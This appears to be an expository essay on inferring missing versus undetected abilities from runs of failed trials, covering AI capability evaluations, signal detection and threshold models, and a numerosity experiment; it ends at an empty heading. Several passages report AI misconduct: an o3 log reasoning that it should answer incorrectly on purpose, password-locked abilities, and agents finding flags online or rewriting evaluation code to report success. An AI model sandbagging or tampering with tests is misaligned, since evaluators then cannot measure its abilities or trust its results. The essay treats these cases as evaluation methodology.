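# Telling absent capabilities from undetected ones with a limited number of test trials

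## What a run of failures can mean

To find out what a person, an animal or an AI system can do, testers set it a task several times and count the successes. A count of zero is hard to interpret. An AI model that solves a task 2% of the time will fail all 50 tries in 36% of 50-try tests (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36), giving it the same score as a model with no ability at all. Developmental psychologists face this problem when they test infants, as do companies and governments when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In a release decision, wrongly concluding that the model can't do something could cause harm.

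### Four explanations

An unbroken run of failures has four broad explanations. The ability may be missing. Success may be possible but rare. The trial may have ended, or the system may have quit, before the ability could show. Or the ability may have gone unused, because nobody asked for it properly or because the system withheld it. These explanations all assume that the scoring works, and sometimes it doesn't. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a scoring bug that led testers to underestimate one model by 16%.

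In the simplest case, a run of failures means the ability is missing. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of English speakers who can't understand a sentence of Mandarin because they don't know the language. Testing them on a thousand more sentences wouldn't change the result.

In test results, a rare ability differs from a missing one only in degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes the reasoning of language models (AI systems that produce text), sorts tasks into those the model has practically zero probability of solving, those it solves now and then, and those it solves reliably. The cutoff for "practically zero" is a matter of choice. Fifty straight failures are some evidence against a success rate of 2%, but almost none against a rate of one in ten thousand, which would produce 50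 straight failures in 99.5% of tests. No finite run of failures can prove that the rate is zero, but a longer run lowers the highest rate that is still believable.

More trials don't help, though, if each trial is too short. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare this to a student who fails a maths problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. A language model's equivalent of pen and paper is the text it writes on the way to an answer. Testers usually cap this with a token budget, the maximum amount of text the model may read and write in one trial. If the budget reliably runs out at step 30 of a 40-step task, ten thousand trials at that budget will all fail. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, from July 2026, reports that scores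 rose with computing power when the institute (AISI, a government body that tests advanced models) varied the budget on seven benchmarks. A test that stops while scores are still rising therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

A system can also fail because it gives up, and a pass rate doesn't distinguish this from other failures. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking puzzles, in which nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 each tried 71 puzzles ten times. Several models gave up partway. After declaring the puzzle impossible or asking the user for help, they tended to write long messages of resignation instead of running commands.

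A run of failures can also mean that an ability is present but unused. In the mirror test for self-recognition, researchers mark an animal's body and watch whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. As Millière and Rathkopf point out, an animal may be able to represent itself but have no wish to remove the mark. A similar problem arises when testing language models. One can ask a model which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank did both, and comparing the probabilities often gave better results. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) concludes more generally that a model's probabilities may contain relevant information that the model fails to use when a prompt asks for a judgement about language.

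Withholding is harder to deal with because the obstacle is the system's own behaviour. In AISI's puzzle runs, one model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were some variant of an apology and a refusal, and AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether the model could solve puzzles it had never attempted. Deliberate failure is rarer, but Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that too good a physics score would bring a penalty, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Researchers can also train a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Repeating the same request does little to help in any of these cases.

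The explanations overlap in practice. A model that stops halfway through a task may be unable or unwilling to continue, and the score is the same either way. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend that testers read the logs, which costs far less than running more trials. In some of the benchmarks they reviewed, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, so a thousand more trials with the same broken tool would mostly have measured the tool's faults.

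### Absent under which conditions?

Psychologists handle these cases with the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone gives two examples of this distinction. Babies know that unsupported objects fall, but their poor control of their hands hides it. They drop their favourite toys, seemingly unaware of gravity, yet when psychologists show them a puppet show, they stare measurably longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers never learn to talk, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky,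 in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. This is much better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak, because the researchers had removed the most likely obstacle.

For machines, where talk of "knowledge" is contentious, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition depends heavily on which conditions count as ideal. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin spell out the conditions using an imaginary appraiser, Kevin, who must tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The conditions include how good the light is, how long he may look at each vase, and whether he can pick it up and feel the glaze. For a language model, they include the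 wording of the prompt, the way the software splits text into pieces, and the method for choosing among likely next words.

Harding and Sharadin think that most machine-learning practitioners work with the rule that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. Under this rule, which they criticise, a model lacks an ability only if no set of conditions lets it succeed reliably, and nobody can test every set. A claim of absence is therefore testable only if it specifies the model, the tools, the token budget and the amount of elicitation (the work of getting a system's best performance out of it). According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that omits this information is really a claim about a testing configuration.

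Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat average human performance on letter analogies such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, found that scores fell, and concluded that the models lacked any general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in a list, which the models of the time did badly unless they could run code. Both sides could agree that these models fail scrambled-alphabet analogies without a code tool, but Lewis and Mitchell's broader conclusion needed evidence that counting was not the obstacle.

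With enough ingenuity, one can excuse any failure, so excuses need a limit. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests a reasonable one. We can still claim that a model has an ability after it fails only if there is a plausible explanation of the failure that is better than the ability's absence. Language models' well-known trouble with counting the letters in "strawberry" has such an explanation. The model receives the word as a few chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so the failure resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. An excuse that nobody can check deserves less weight. Someone who blames the prompt, for example, should be able to produce a better one.

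### When guessing works and when it doesn't

How to interpret a failure also depends on the test's chance level, which is how often a system with no ability would succeed. Kevin has two answers to choose from, so he would be right half the time by guessing, and one correct verdict is almost no evidence of ability. In a test like this, a weak ability shows up as a score slightly above 50%. A model that is right 55% of the time will average 27.5 correct answers in 50 trials, but a guesser will get 28 or more in about 24% of such tests. Distinguishing the two takes around 600 trials, if the tester accepts a 5% risk of crediting a guesser and a 20% risk of missing the weak ability.

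An unbroken run of failures would be very surprising on a two-option test. A model guessing at random would get 50 such questions wrong in a row about once in a million billion tests. A model that got them all wrong would have to have some way of telling which answers were right, and be either misreading the instructions or avoiding those answers on purpose.

On open-ended tasks, by contrast, a model is very unlikely to succeed by chance. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its vocabulary. It can produce any answer, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would produce a particular ten-token answer only about once in 10^47 attempts. AISI's hacking puzzles are close to this kind of task, because the model must find and submit a hidden string, the "flag". AISI set no limit on the number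 of submissions, but no transcript was short enough to suggest that a model had guessed the flag. When a lucky guess is this unlikely, a single success shows that the model can do the task, however many times it has failed, and the remaining question is how often it succeeds.

But someone has to verify that a success reflects the capability being tested. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases of agents (AI models that act through software tools) finding the flags in online blogs, copying a bug fix from a project's later history, and rewriting the evaluation code so that it reported success. A correct answer can also be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

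Harding and Sharadin hold that having an ability means succeeding more or less reliably, which a single solved puzzle does not show. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), strong models did reasonably well on ordering problems within a limited range of complexity, but still failed the paper's standard for competence across the whole family of problems. Requiring reliable success is right for many purposes. Dangerous abilities are an exception, because an attacker who can try a thousand times doesn't need a reliable tool. Harding and Sharadin allow for this exception, saying there may be cause for concern if there is any situation in which the model succeeds.

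### The statistical vocabulary

Seven terms cover most of what a tester needs to state these problems exactly. The examples reuse the model with the 2% success rate where possible.

- A *trial* is one attempt at a task under stated conditions, which the tester scores as a success or a failure. One AISI model's single run at one hacking puzzle is a trial.
- Trials are *independent* if, once we know the success probability, the result of one tells us nothing more about the others. If a bug cuts the instructions off every prompt, all 50 trials fail together and are worth about as much as one.
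- A *false negative* is a test result that misses an ability which is there. The 2% model produces one whenever it fails all 50 trials and the tester reports that it can't do the task.
- *Power* is the probability that a test detects an ability of a given strength if it is there. Fifty trials have a 64% chance of catching the 2% ability at least once, and about 150 trials raise that to 95%.
- A *confidence bound* is the most extreme value still compatible with the result at a chosen level of confidence. After 50 failures and no success, the 95% upper bound on the success probability is 5.8%, or roughly three divided by the number of trials.
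- A *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Fifty failures are certain if the model can never succeed and 36% likely if it succeeds 2% of the time, so they favour absence by about 2.7 to 1.
- A *prior probability* is how likely a hypothesis was before the test. A tester who began with even odds between "never" and "2% of the time" should end up 73% confident of absence after the 50 failures, while one who began 90% sure of the 2% ability, perhaps because a closely related model had it, should end up at only 23%.

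## Detection experiments and the dispute over thresholds

A system can also fail a test because it requires too much evidence before it answers. Psychologists have studied this mostly in yes-no detection experiments. An observer sits in the dark in front of a screen that flashes a faint light on some trials and stays blank on others. After each trial, the observer says whether there was a light. The hit rate (H) is the share of light trials that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of blank trials that do.

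The hit rate alone is a poor measure of eyesight, since anyone can raise it to 100% by always saying "yes" or lower it to zero by always saying "no". Inferring eyesight from the two rates requires a theory of how the observer decides. Psychologists have argued over which theory is right since the 1950s, and the rival theories differ greatly on how much a run of misses should count against the observer.

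### Evidence and a criterion

Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* starts with someone walking down a street on a foggy night, trying to tell whether a person is ahead. The walker hears footsteps, sees a faint outline and perhaps smells perfume. The theory assumes that the brain combines these cues into one number, the strength of the evidence. This number varies from one occasion to the next even if the street doesn't change, because fog, light and nerve cells are noisy, but it is higher on average when someone is there.

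In the simplest version, the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread on blank trials and light trials. If we set the scale so that blank trials have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, light trials have a mean of d′, the sensitivity. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion, c.

If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x, the two rates are

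F = Φ(−c)

H = Φ(d′ − c)

Let z be the reverse of Φ, so that it turns a share back into a position on the curve. Then z(F) = −c and z(H) = d′ − c, and subtracting one from the other removes the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

An observer with 60% hits and 20% false alarms has z values of 0.25 and −0.84, so d′ is about 1.1. If the observer becomes more cautious, both rates fall, but d′ should stay the same.

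Observers have good reasons to move the criterion. One is how often lights occur, and another is what each mistake costs. Landy gives the placement that earns the most on average:

c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × [ln(odds against a signal) + ln(payoff ratio)]

The payoff ratio is what the observer gains by being right instead of wrong on a blank trial, divided by the same gain on a light trial. For an airport baggage screener, bombs are very rare, which favours a high criterion, but missing one is a disaster, which favours a low one. People tend to move their criterion in the right direction but, as Landy reports, not all the way to the value the formula gives.

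### The threshold alternative

The older idea is that the senses have a threshold, a limit that a stimulus must exceed to have any effect. The idea is intuitive, and people today interpret sudden collapses in an AI model's scores, as on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in a similar way.

In the high-threshold model, a light crosses the threshold with probability s, and the observer then says "yes". If it doesn't cross, the observer has no information at all and guesses "yes" with probability g. The threshold is "high" in the sense that noise alone never reaches it, so every false alarm is a guess:

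H = s + (1 − s)g

F = g

Solving for s gives (H − F)/(1 − F), a standard correction for guessing. For the observer with 60% hits and 20% false alarms, s = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so half the lights cross the threshold.

Both models fit that one pair of rates perfectly. They come apart when the observer becomes more or less willing to say "yes".

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate if d′ = 1.1 | Hit rate if s = 0.5 |
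|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 75% |
| 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 5% | 29% | 52.5% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves. Signal detection theory predicts a smooth arch from the bottom left corner to the top right, which becomes a straight line with a slope of one if both rates are converted to z values. The high-threshold model predicts a straight line on the untransformed graph, from s on the left edge to the top right corner.

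The bottom row of the table matters most for claims of absence. An observer who almost never raises a false alarm still detects half the lights under the threshold model, but only about 2% under signal detection theory. Suppose a tester shows 50 lights and gets no hits. Under the threshold model (s = 0.5), an observer who can see the lights would produce this result about once in a million billion tests, so the tester could safely conclude that the observer can't see them. Under signal detection theory (d′ = 1.1), a sighted observer would produce it in about 31% of tests. A blind observer with the same false-alarm rate would score zero about 95% of the time, so the 50 misses favour blindness by only 3 to 1.

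This observer may also be behaving reasonably. For d′ = 1.1, equal payoffs and 16 blank trials for every light, Landy's formula gives a best criterion with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. An observer who used that criterion to be right as often as possible would miss 98% of the lights.

Calculating d′ doesn't solve the tester's problem, because z is infinite at rates of 0% and 100%. The usual fix, which Landy describes, is to add half a trial to every cell of the results. If the tester runs 50 light trials and 50 blank ones and the observer says "no" to all of them, both corrected rates are 0.5/51 and d′ is exactly zero, which indicates no sensitivity even though the observer has plenty. More trials of the same kind would eventually fix this, but another method takes much less testing.

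Fewer trials are needed if the observer can't answer "no". In a two-alternative forced-choice task, the light always appears in one of two places or at one of two times, and the observer has to say which. An observer who picks the alternative with the stronger evidence will be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), which is 78% for d′ = 1.1. The high-threshold observer will be right 75% of the time, so the test works well whichever model is true. At the same risks of error, 18 trials are enough to tell a 78% success rate from guessing, while a 55% rate needed around 600. People sometimes favour one of the two positions, so the method is less free of bias than its reputation suggests, and the light should appear in each position equally often. The comparison of sentence probabilities by Hu and Frank, described earlier, is a similar test for language models.

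### Second guesses

In *Decision processes in perception* (1961), Swets, Tanner and Birdsall looked for a sharper test of the high threshold. They presented a light at one of four times, and observers named the time they thought most likely and then their second choice.

Under the high-threshold model, only the light can cross the threshold, and the observer picks the interval in which it does. A wrong first answer therefore means that the light didn't cross. The second answer is then a guess among the three remaining intervals and should be right one time in three, however bright the light.

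Signal detection theory predicts more accurate second guesses. When the first guess is wrong, it is usually because a single blank interval happened to produce stronger evidence than the light, so the light often ranks second. With d′ = 1, about 55% of first guesses should be right, and so should about 55% of the second guesses that follow an error.

The second guesses beat chance. Solomon (2007), in *Contrast discrimination*, calls this crucial evidence for "faint hallucinations", sensations that occur without a stimulus and are sometimes stronger than those a real stimulus causes. But the simplest signal detection model didn't fit either, because it predicted more accurate second guesses than observers made. Swets, Tanner and Birdsall corrected this by assuming that the evidence becomes more variable as the signal gets stronger, with the standard deviation growing by about 0.25 for each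 unit of average evidence. For a light whose evidence averages 1, this change hardly affects the accuracy of first guesses (about 54%) but lowers that of second guesses to about 47%.

This change to the theory is somewhat ad hoc, and Solomon points out that other changes have similar effects. An observer might monitor many sensory channels, only one of which responds to the light, and be misled by the noise in the rest. Or there might be a threshold after all, low enough for noise to cross.

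Solomon's own experiment used striped patches that appeared in four positions at once for 0.18 seconds. In the condition closest to the 1961 experiment, only one of the four positions contained a patch. Two of the three observers gave results much like the original ones, with the standard deviation growing by 0.26 to 0.28 per unit. The third observer, Solomon himself, made second guesses that looked like those of someone with a high threshold.

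Solomon ran 1,800 of these trials on himself, 540 on a colleague and 180 on the third observer. On his own data, the best low-threshold model was more than a thousand times as likely as the best model with growing variability. For the observer with 180 trials, the likelihoods of the three modified signal detection models were within a factor of three of one another. It takes many more trials to find out why second guesses beat chance than to show that they do.

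He had no firm explanation for his own odd result. The noise in his visual system may never have been strong enough to pass for a patch, or he may have ignored what he saw and picked his second answers more or less at random. The second possibility resembles the give-up model, in which an observer has usable evidence and stops using it, and chance-level second guesses can't rule it out. When all four patches were clearly visible and the task was to find the one with the strongest contrast, his second guesses were well above chance, as were everyone else's. Earlier replications had been mixed too. In one from 1963, only one of three observers beat chance on second guesses.

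Results from a different task were much closer to the threshold prediction. Yellott and Curnow (1967), in *Second choices in a visual span of apprehension task*, showed four students grids of 16 letters for 3 to 7 milliseconds. Each grid contained exactly one of the letters S, T and U, and the students had to say which. About half of their first choices were right. After an error two letters remained, so chance was 50%, and the four students' second choices were right 53%, 53%, 54% and 51% of the time. None of these rates differed significantly from chance, and Yellott and Curnow concluded that second choices carried little or no information about the display.

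It is safer to say that the students had little information for their second choices than that they had none. The four students made roughly 2,400 second choices and got about 53% right, which pure guessing would achieve less than 2% of the time. Still, the simplest signal detection model would predict about 61%, so the threshold model is much more accurate here. This may be because the task involves searching. Someone who hasn't reached the right part of the grid before it vanishes has no evidence, whereas someone watching the spot where a light will appear nearly always gets some.

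### Lower thresholds, and more of them

The second-choice experiment is evidence against a threshold that noise never crosses, but much weaker evidence against other kinds of threshold. In *A threshold theory for simple detection experiments* (1963), the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a low threshold. In his theory, the observer is always in one of two states, "detect" or "no detect", and noise as well as a signal can trigger the "detect" state.

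Suppose a light triggers the "detect" state 60% of the time and a blank triggers it 20% of the time. In a four-interval experiment, an observer who prefers "detect" intervals and otherwise guesses would get 49% of first choices right. After an error, 47% of second choices would be right, because the light and a blank often both trigger the state and the observer picks the blank first. That is well above the one in three expected by chance, even though the model has no graded evidence.

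Landy describes the ROC curve for this kind of model as two straight lines that meet at a corner. In the example, the corner is at 20% false alarms and 60% hits. An observer who wants fewer false alarms has to say "no" in some of the "detect" states, which reduces hits in the same proportion. At 5% false alarms the hit rate is 15%, and at 0.1% it is 0.3%. So an observer with a low threshold can seem even less able to see the light than one with graded evidence. The cautious observer in the bottom row of the earlier table still reports half the lights only because the threshold there is high.

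Two-high-threshold models are popular in research on memory. The participant studies a list of words and then has to say whether each test word was on it. An old word crosses one threshold and the participant recognises it, or a new word crosses a second threshold and the participant knows that it is new. Otherwise the participant guesses. If the probability of crossing is s for both kinds of word,

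H = s + (1 − s)g

F = (1 − s)g

and the ability is simply s = H − F. The ROC curve is again a straight line. This model also allows second choices to beat chance, since a participant who has ruled out some of the new words has fewer left to choose from.

Measured ROC curves usually bend, which seems to count against any model that predicts straight lines. Researchers often get the whole curve from one session by asking for confidence ratings. With a five-point scale, they can count only a 5 as "yes", then a 4 or 5, and so on, which gives four points on the curve. Defenders of threshold models reply that some people who definitely recognise a word press 4 instead of 5, and that this alone is enough to bend the curve.

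Province and Rouder avoided this problem in *Evidence for discrete-state processing in recognition memory* (2012). If memory has only a few states, studying a word more often should make people recognise it more often without changing how they use the rating scale once they do. That is roughly what they found. David Kellen and Karl Christoph Klauer have published evidence on both sides. In 2014, in a modern version of the second-choice experiment, they had people rank several words by how likely each was to have been studied, and the results favoured graded memory. A year later they reanalysed published confidence ratings with a different test and found them consistent with discrete states. The question still seems open for memory of words.

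Recent studies of visual memory provide strong evidence against thresholds. Researchers commonly show people a few coloured squares, wait a moment, show one again and ask whether its colour has changed. They then use a formula based on a threshold model to estimate how many squares the person remembered, usually multiplying the number of squares by H − F, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Williams and colleagues (2022), in *You cannot "count" how many items people remember in visual working memory*, found that the simplest signal detection model fitted confidence ratings without assuming that any answers were pure guesses. When they got people to shift their criterion, the estimated number of remembered squares rose by about 30%, although the people's memories had not changed.

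The correction for guessing in the high-threshold model has the same problem. For the observer with d′ = 1.1, it gives an estimated share of lights detected of 50% at the relaxed criterion, 25% when false alarms fall to 5%, and 2% when they fall to 0.1%. A tester who trusted the formula would conclude that the observer's sight was failing, although d′ had not changed.

### Language models as observers

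In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) applied these methods to three fairly small language models. Two were trained to follow instructions (Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct) and one was not (Llama-3-8B-Base). Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. The model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token at a low temperature but often picks others at a high one.

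Cacioli adapted the light-detection experiment to language models by counting a correct answer as signal and a wrong one as noise. The evidence was the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer, a rough measure of its confidence. Cacioli divided this evidence into 20 bands and treated each boundary as a criterion, which produced an ROC curve for each model at each temperature. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has stronger evidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It equals the score on a two-alternative forced-choice task, where a guesser scores 0.5 and a perfect observer scores 1.

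With people, experimenters can shift the criterion by changing the payoffs, and sensitivity stays about the same. Cacioli preregistered the prediction that temperature would likewise shift language models' criterion without changing their sensitivity much, up to a temperature of 1, but the prediction failed. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2, the criterion moved steadily from extremely lenient about weak evidence to somewhat less lenient, but sensitivity, measured by the area under the curve, also rose by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the model and question set.

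The models' answers got worse at high temperatures, so the larger area is not evidence of greater knowledge. On one set of trivia questions, the area for the base model rose from 0.75 to 0.86 while its accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. Cacioli's explanation is that a higher temperature spreads out the evidence and so separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Presumably the model gave low probabilities to many of the extra wrong answers, which made them easy to spot.

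A more serious problem is that changing the temperature can change the model's answer, and therefore what it is "detecting", whereas a person who becomes more cautious about reporting lights is still looking at the same lights. Telling a model to be cautious worked no better. It made the two instruction-trained models refuse 8% to 11% of questions and lowered their sensitivity, but hardly moved the criterion. So far, nobody seems to have found a way to shift a language model's criterion as cleanly as payoffs shift a person's.

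A second finding is relevant to models that seem unable to do something after training. At a temperature of 1, the two Llama models had nearly the same sensitivity on the trivia questions (1.39 and 1.45) but quite different criteria. Cacioli takes this as a sign that instruction training mainly changes how a model responds and doesn't affect its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But at a temperature of 0.1, the same two models had sensitivities of 1.43 and 1.03, so the conclusion depends on the temperature.

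The measurements have problems too, because average log-probability depends on how fluent an answer is as well as whether it is true. When Cacioli had the models score the reference answers, they usually scored these no higher than their own mistakes, and often lower. They scored the reference answers well above randomly chosen wrong answers, so the scores partly reflected truth, but the models' own phrasing raised the scores of their mistakes relative to correct answers worded by someone else.

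A human check of 1,200 judgements found that the automatic scoring had also missed 30% of the correct answers, often because the model was wordy or used a name that wasn't on the list of accepted answers. Cacioli argues that this can't affect comparisons between temperatures because the same questions produce the same wordy answers at every temperature. That is hard to reconcile with the study's main finding that temperature changes the answers.

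In all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set, evidence for correct answers varied more than evidence for wrong ones. This gives the ROC curve a slope below one when both axes are z-transformed. At a temperature of 1, the slopes were around 0.6 for the instruction-trained models and 0.8 for the base model, compared with about 0.8 for people recognising words.

The slope strongly affects how blind a cautious observer appears. If an observer has 60% hits at 20% false alarms, lowering false alarms to 0.1% reduces the hit rate to 2% with a slope of 1, 6% with a slope of 0.8, and 14% with a slope of 0.6. Fifty signal trials would produce at least one hit 69% of the time with a slope of 1, but more than 99.9% of the time with a slope of 0.6. To determine how many trials a very cautious system needs, a tester therefore has to measure the slope first, at criteria relaxed enough to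 produce some hits.

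## Telling 50 dots from 51: smooth decline or giving up

When an observer must pick one of two alternatives, a strict criterion can't mask their ability, but they may still stop trying. Signal detection theory predicts that accuracy falls gradually towards 50% as the alternatives get more alike, and reaches it only when they are identical. An observer who finds the task hopeless might start pressing keys at random well before that, much as an AI system might stop partway through a long puzzle. Both kinds of observer score close to 50% on very hard trials, and few experiments run enough trials to tell them apart.

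Sanford and Halberda (2023), in *Successful Discrimination of Tiny Numerical Differences*, tested 412 psychology undergraduates. On each trial, a student saw two groups of dots and said which had more. Half of the students saw the groups one after the other, for one second each, and the other half saw them side by side for one second. One group always had more dots, but it had the larger total area on only half of the trials.

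Each student did four blocks of trials. Each block began with 24 easier comparisons (30 dots against 20, 40 against 30 and 50 against 40), followed by 56 trials at one hard ratio (21:20, 31:30, 41:40 or 51:50). In pilot tests, people had no confidence in their answers at 51:50.

Sanford and Halberda excluded two students who scored far below the rest. The other 410 got 86.0% right at 30:20 and 51.3% right at 51:50. The second score is only 1.3 points above chance, but 410 people guessing at random would average that high in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

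### The two models

The signal detection model assumes that an observer's impression of n dots varies around a mean of n, with a standard deviation of w × n. The Weber fraction, w, measures how imprecise the observer is. The best fit for the whole group of observers was w = 0.157, so an impression of 50 dots is typically off by about 8. When an observer compares 51 dots with 50, the true difference is one dot, but the noise in the perceived difference has a standard deviation of about 11 dots (0.157 × √(51² + 50²)). The model therefore predicts that the larger group will seem larger 53.6% of the time.

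The model also includes a guess rate, g, which is the share of trials on which the observer guesses however easy the comparison is. If r is the larger number divided by the smaller, the probability of a correct answer is

p = (1 − g)[1 − ½ erfc((r − 1)/(w√2·√(1 + r²)))] + g/2

The square bracket is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below (r − 1)/(w√(1 + r²)), which is the difference divided by the noise. With the fitted guess rate of 0.214, the formula gives an accuracy of 52.8% at 51:50.

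The give-up model adds a guess boundary, b:

p = (1 − g)[1 − ½ erfc((r − b − 1)/(w√2·√(1 + (r − b)²)))] + g/2 if r is above 1 + b

p = 0.5 if r is below 1 + b

Here accuracy falls to 50% at a ratio of 1 + b and stays there for anything harder. Giving up on hard comparisons differs from the guessing that g describes, which lowers accuracy on easy and hard trials alike. Halberda had some reason to take the idea seriously, because results he and Lisa Feigenson published in 2008 looked consistent with it.

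The best-fitting boundary for the group was 0.004, meaning people would start guessing at about 251 dots against 250. At the ratios in the experiment, the two fitted curves are almost identical. When Sanford and Halberda fitted each person separately, the signal detection model did better for 398 of the 410, and they concluded that accuracy declines smoothly, with no point at which people drop to chance.

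### How many trials a small advantage takes

When someone guesses on n two-option trials, the share of correct answers averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A one-sided 5% test credits the person with an ability if the share is at least 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5. For an able person to pass four times out of five, their true accuracy, 0.5 + δ, has to be another 0.84 standard deviations above that line:

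δ = (1.645 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n

n ≈ 1.55/δ²

Because δ is squared, an advantage half as large takes four times as many trials.

| True accuracy | Trials needed | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | The weak ability in the first example of guessing |
| 52.8% | 2,000 | Prediction of the fitted curve for 51:50 |
| 51.3% | 9,100 | Observed at 51:50, all participants |
| 50.5% | 62,000 | Observed at 51:50, groups side by side |
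| 50.08% | 2.4 million | Predicted for judging 3,001 grains of sand heavier than 3,000 |

One person's 56 trials therefore give almost no evidence of whether that person is guessing. Passing the test takes at least 35 right answers, which a guesser gets about 4% of the time and someone with a true accuracy of 51.3% gets about 6% of the time. Even a score of 35 is only 1.4 times as likely from someone with that accuracy as from a guesser. The experiment worked because its 410 people together did 22,960 trials at 51:50, enough to detect an accuracy of 51.3% about 99% of the time.

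The result looks weaker when split by condition. Students who saw the groups one after the other got 52.0% right at 51:50, which was clearly above chance. Those who saw them side by side got 50.5% right, which was not clearly above chance (p = .20). Sanford and Halberda suggest that these students did worse because they had half as much time to look. That may be so, but the result doesn't show that the students were guessing. The 202 students did about 11,300 trials at this ratio, less than a fifth of the number needed to detect 50.5% accuracy reliably, and the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 49.7% to 51.3%. They may have had no usable information, or as much as the average participant in the experiment.

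### Does the result rule out giving up?

It rules out the simplest version, in which everyone starts guessing at some ratio easier than 51:50. Other versions survive.

The fitted curve gives 52.8% accuracy at 51:50, but people achieved 51.3%. The standard error of that average is about 0.3 points, so the gap is more than four standard errors. At 21:20 the curve seems too low, giving 56.8% where Scientific American's *Humans Can Spot Tiny Numerical Differences* reports "nearly 60 percent". If that is right, accuracy fell faster over the hard ratios than the signal detection model allows. Giving up would have this effect, but so might noise that grows differently than the model assumes.

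The count of 398 out of 410 is less impressive than it sounds. Sanford and Halberda compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower is better. The give-up model has one more parameter. If the BIC counts trials in the usual way, that adds 5.8 points to the model's score, the natural logarithm of the 320 trials each person completed.

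An imaginary student could match the group on the easy trials but guess on all 224 hard ones. The group's signal detection curve predicts accuracies of only 53% to 57% on those hard trials, so it would fit this student only about 2 points worse, on average, than a curve that is flat at 50%. That difference is smaller than the penalty of 5.8, so the BIC would usually assign this student to the signal detection model too, even though the student gave up on every hard trial. We therefore can't use the individual comparisons to count how many people gave up.

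The group comparison has a similar problem. The signal detection model scored 162,482 and the give-up model 162,486.1, so the simpler signal detection model was better by 4.1 points. But with about 131,000 trials in the pooled data, the penalty for the give-up model's extra parameter is 11.8 points, and before that penalty it fitted better by 7.7. Akaike's information criterion adds only 2 points per parameter, so it would have favored the give-up model. This doesn't prove there is a boundary at 0.004, because the pooled fit treats 410 different people as one observer, and mixing people could distort the curve in the same way. But the simpler model's better score doesn't show that the boundary is zero either.

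It would be very hard to show directly that people can tell 251 dots from 250. The signal detection curve predicts an accuracy of about 50.6%, and it would take around 49,000 trials to tell that from guessing. If people fell as far short of the curve as they did at 51:50, it would take more than 200,000.

A group average also hides differences between people. Suppose that a little over half of the students gave up at 51:50 and scored 50%, while the rest kept going and scored 52.8%, as the curve predicts. The average would be 51.3%, as observed. It would also be 51.3% if every student gave up on about half of the trials. The spread of individual scores doesn't help much in telling these two cases apart. Their standard deviation was 6.4 points, and 410 people tossing coins 56 times each would have one of about 6.7, so any real differences between the students can't be distinguished from chance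 variation.

An experimenter would need something like 2,000 trials from one person, or a couple of hours of testing, to find out whether that person gives up at 51:50. It would also help to vary how much encouragement people get. Sanford and Halberda began each block with easy comparisons and gradually made them harder, a procedure that earlier work had found to affect how well children discriminate numbers. This is a sensible way to get people's best performance, but it may also have kept them from giving up. The result might have been different with 56 hard trials and no warm-up.

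### Why a hard limit seems obvious

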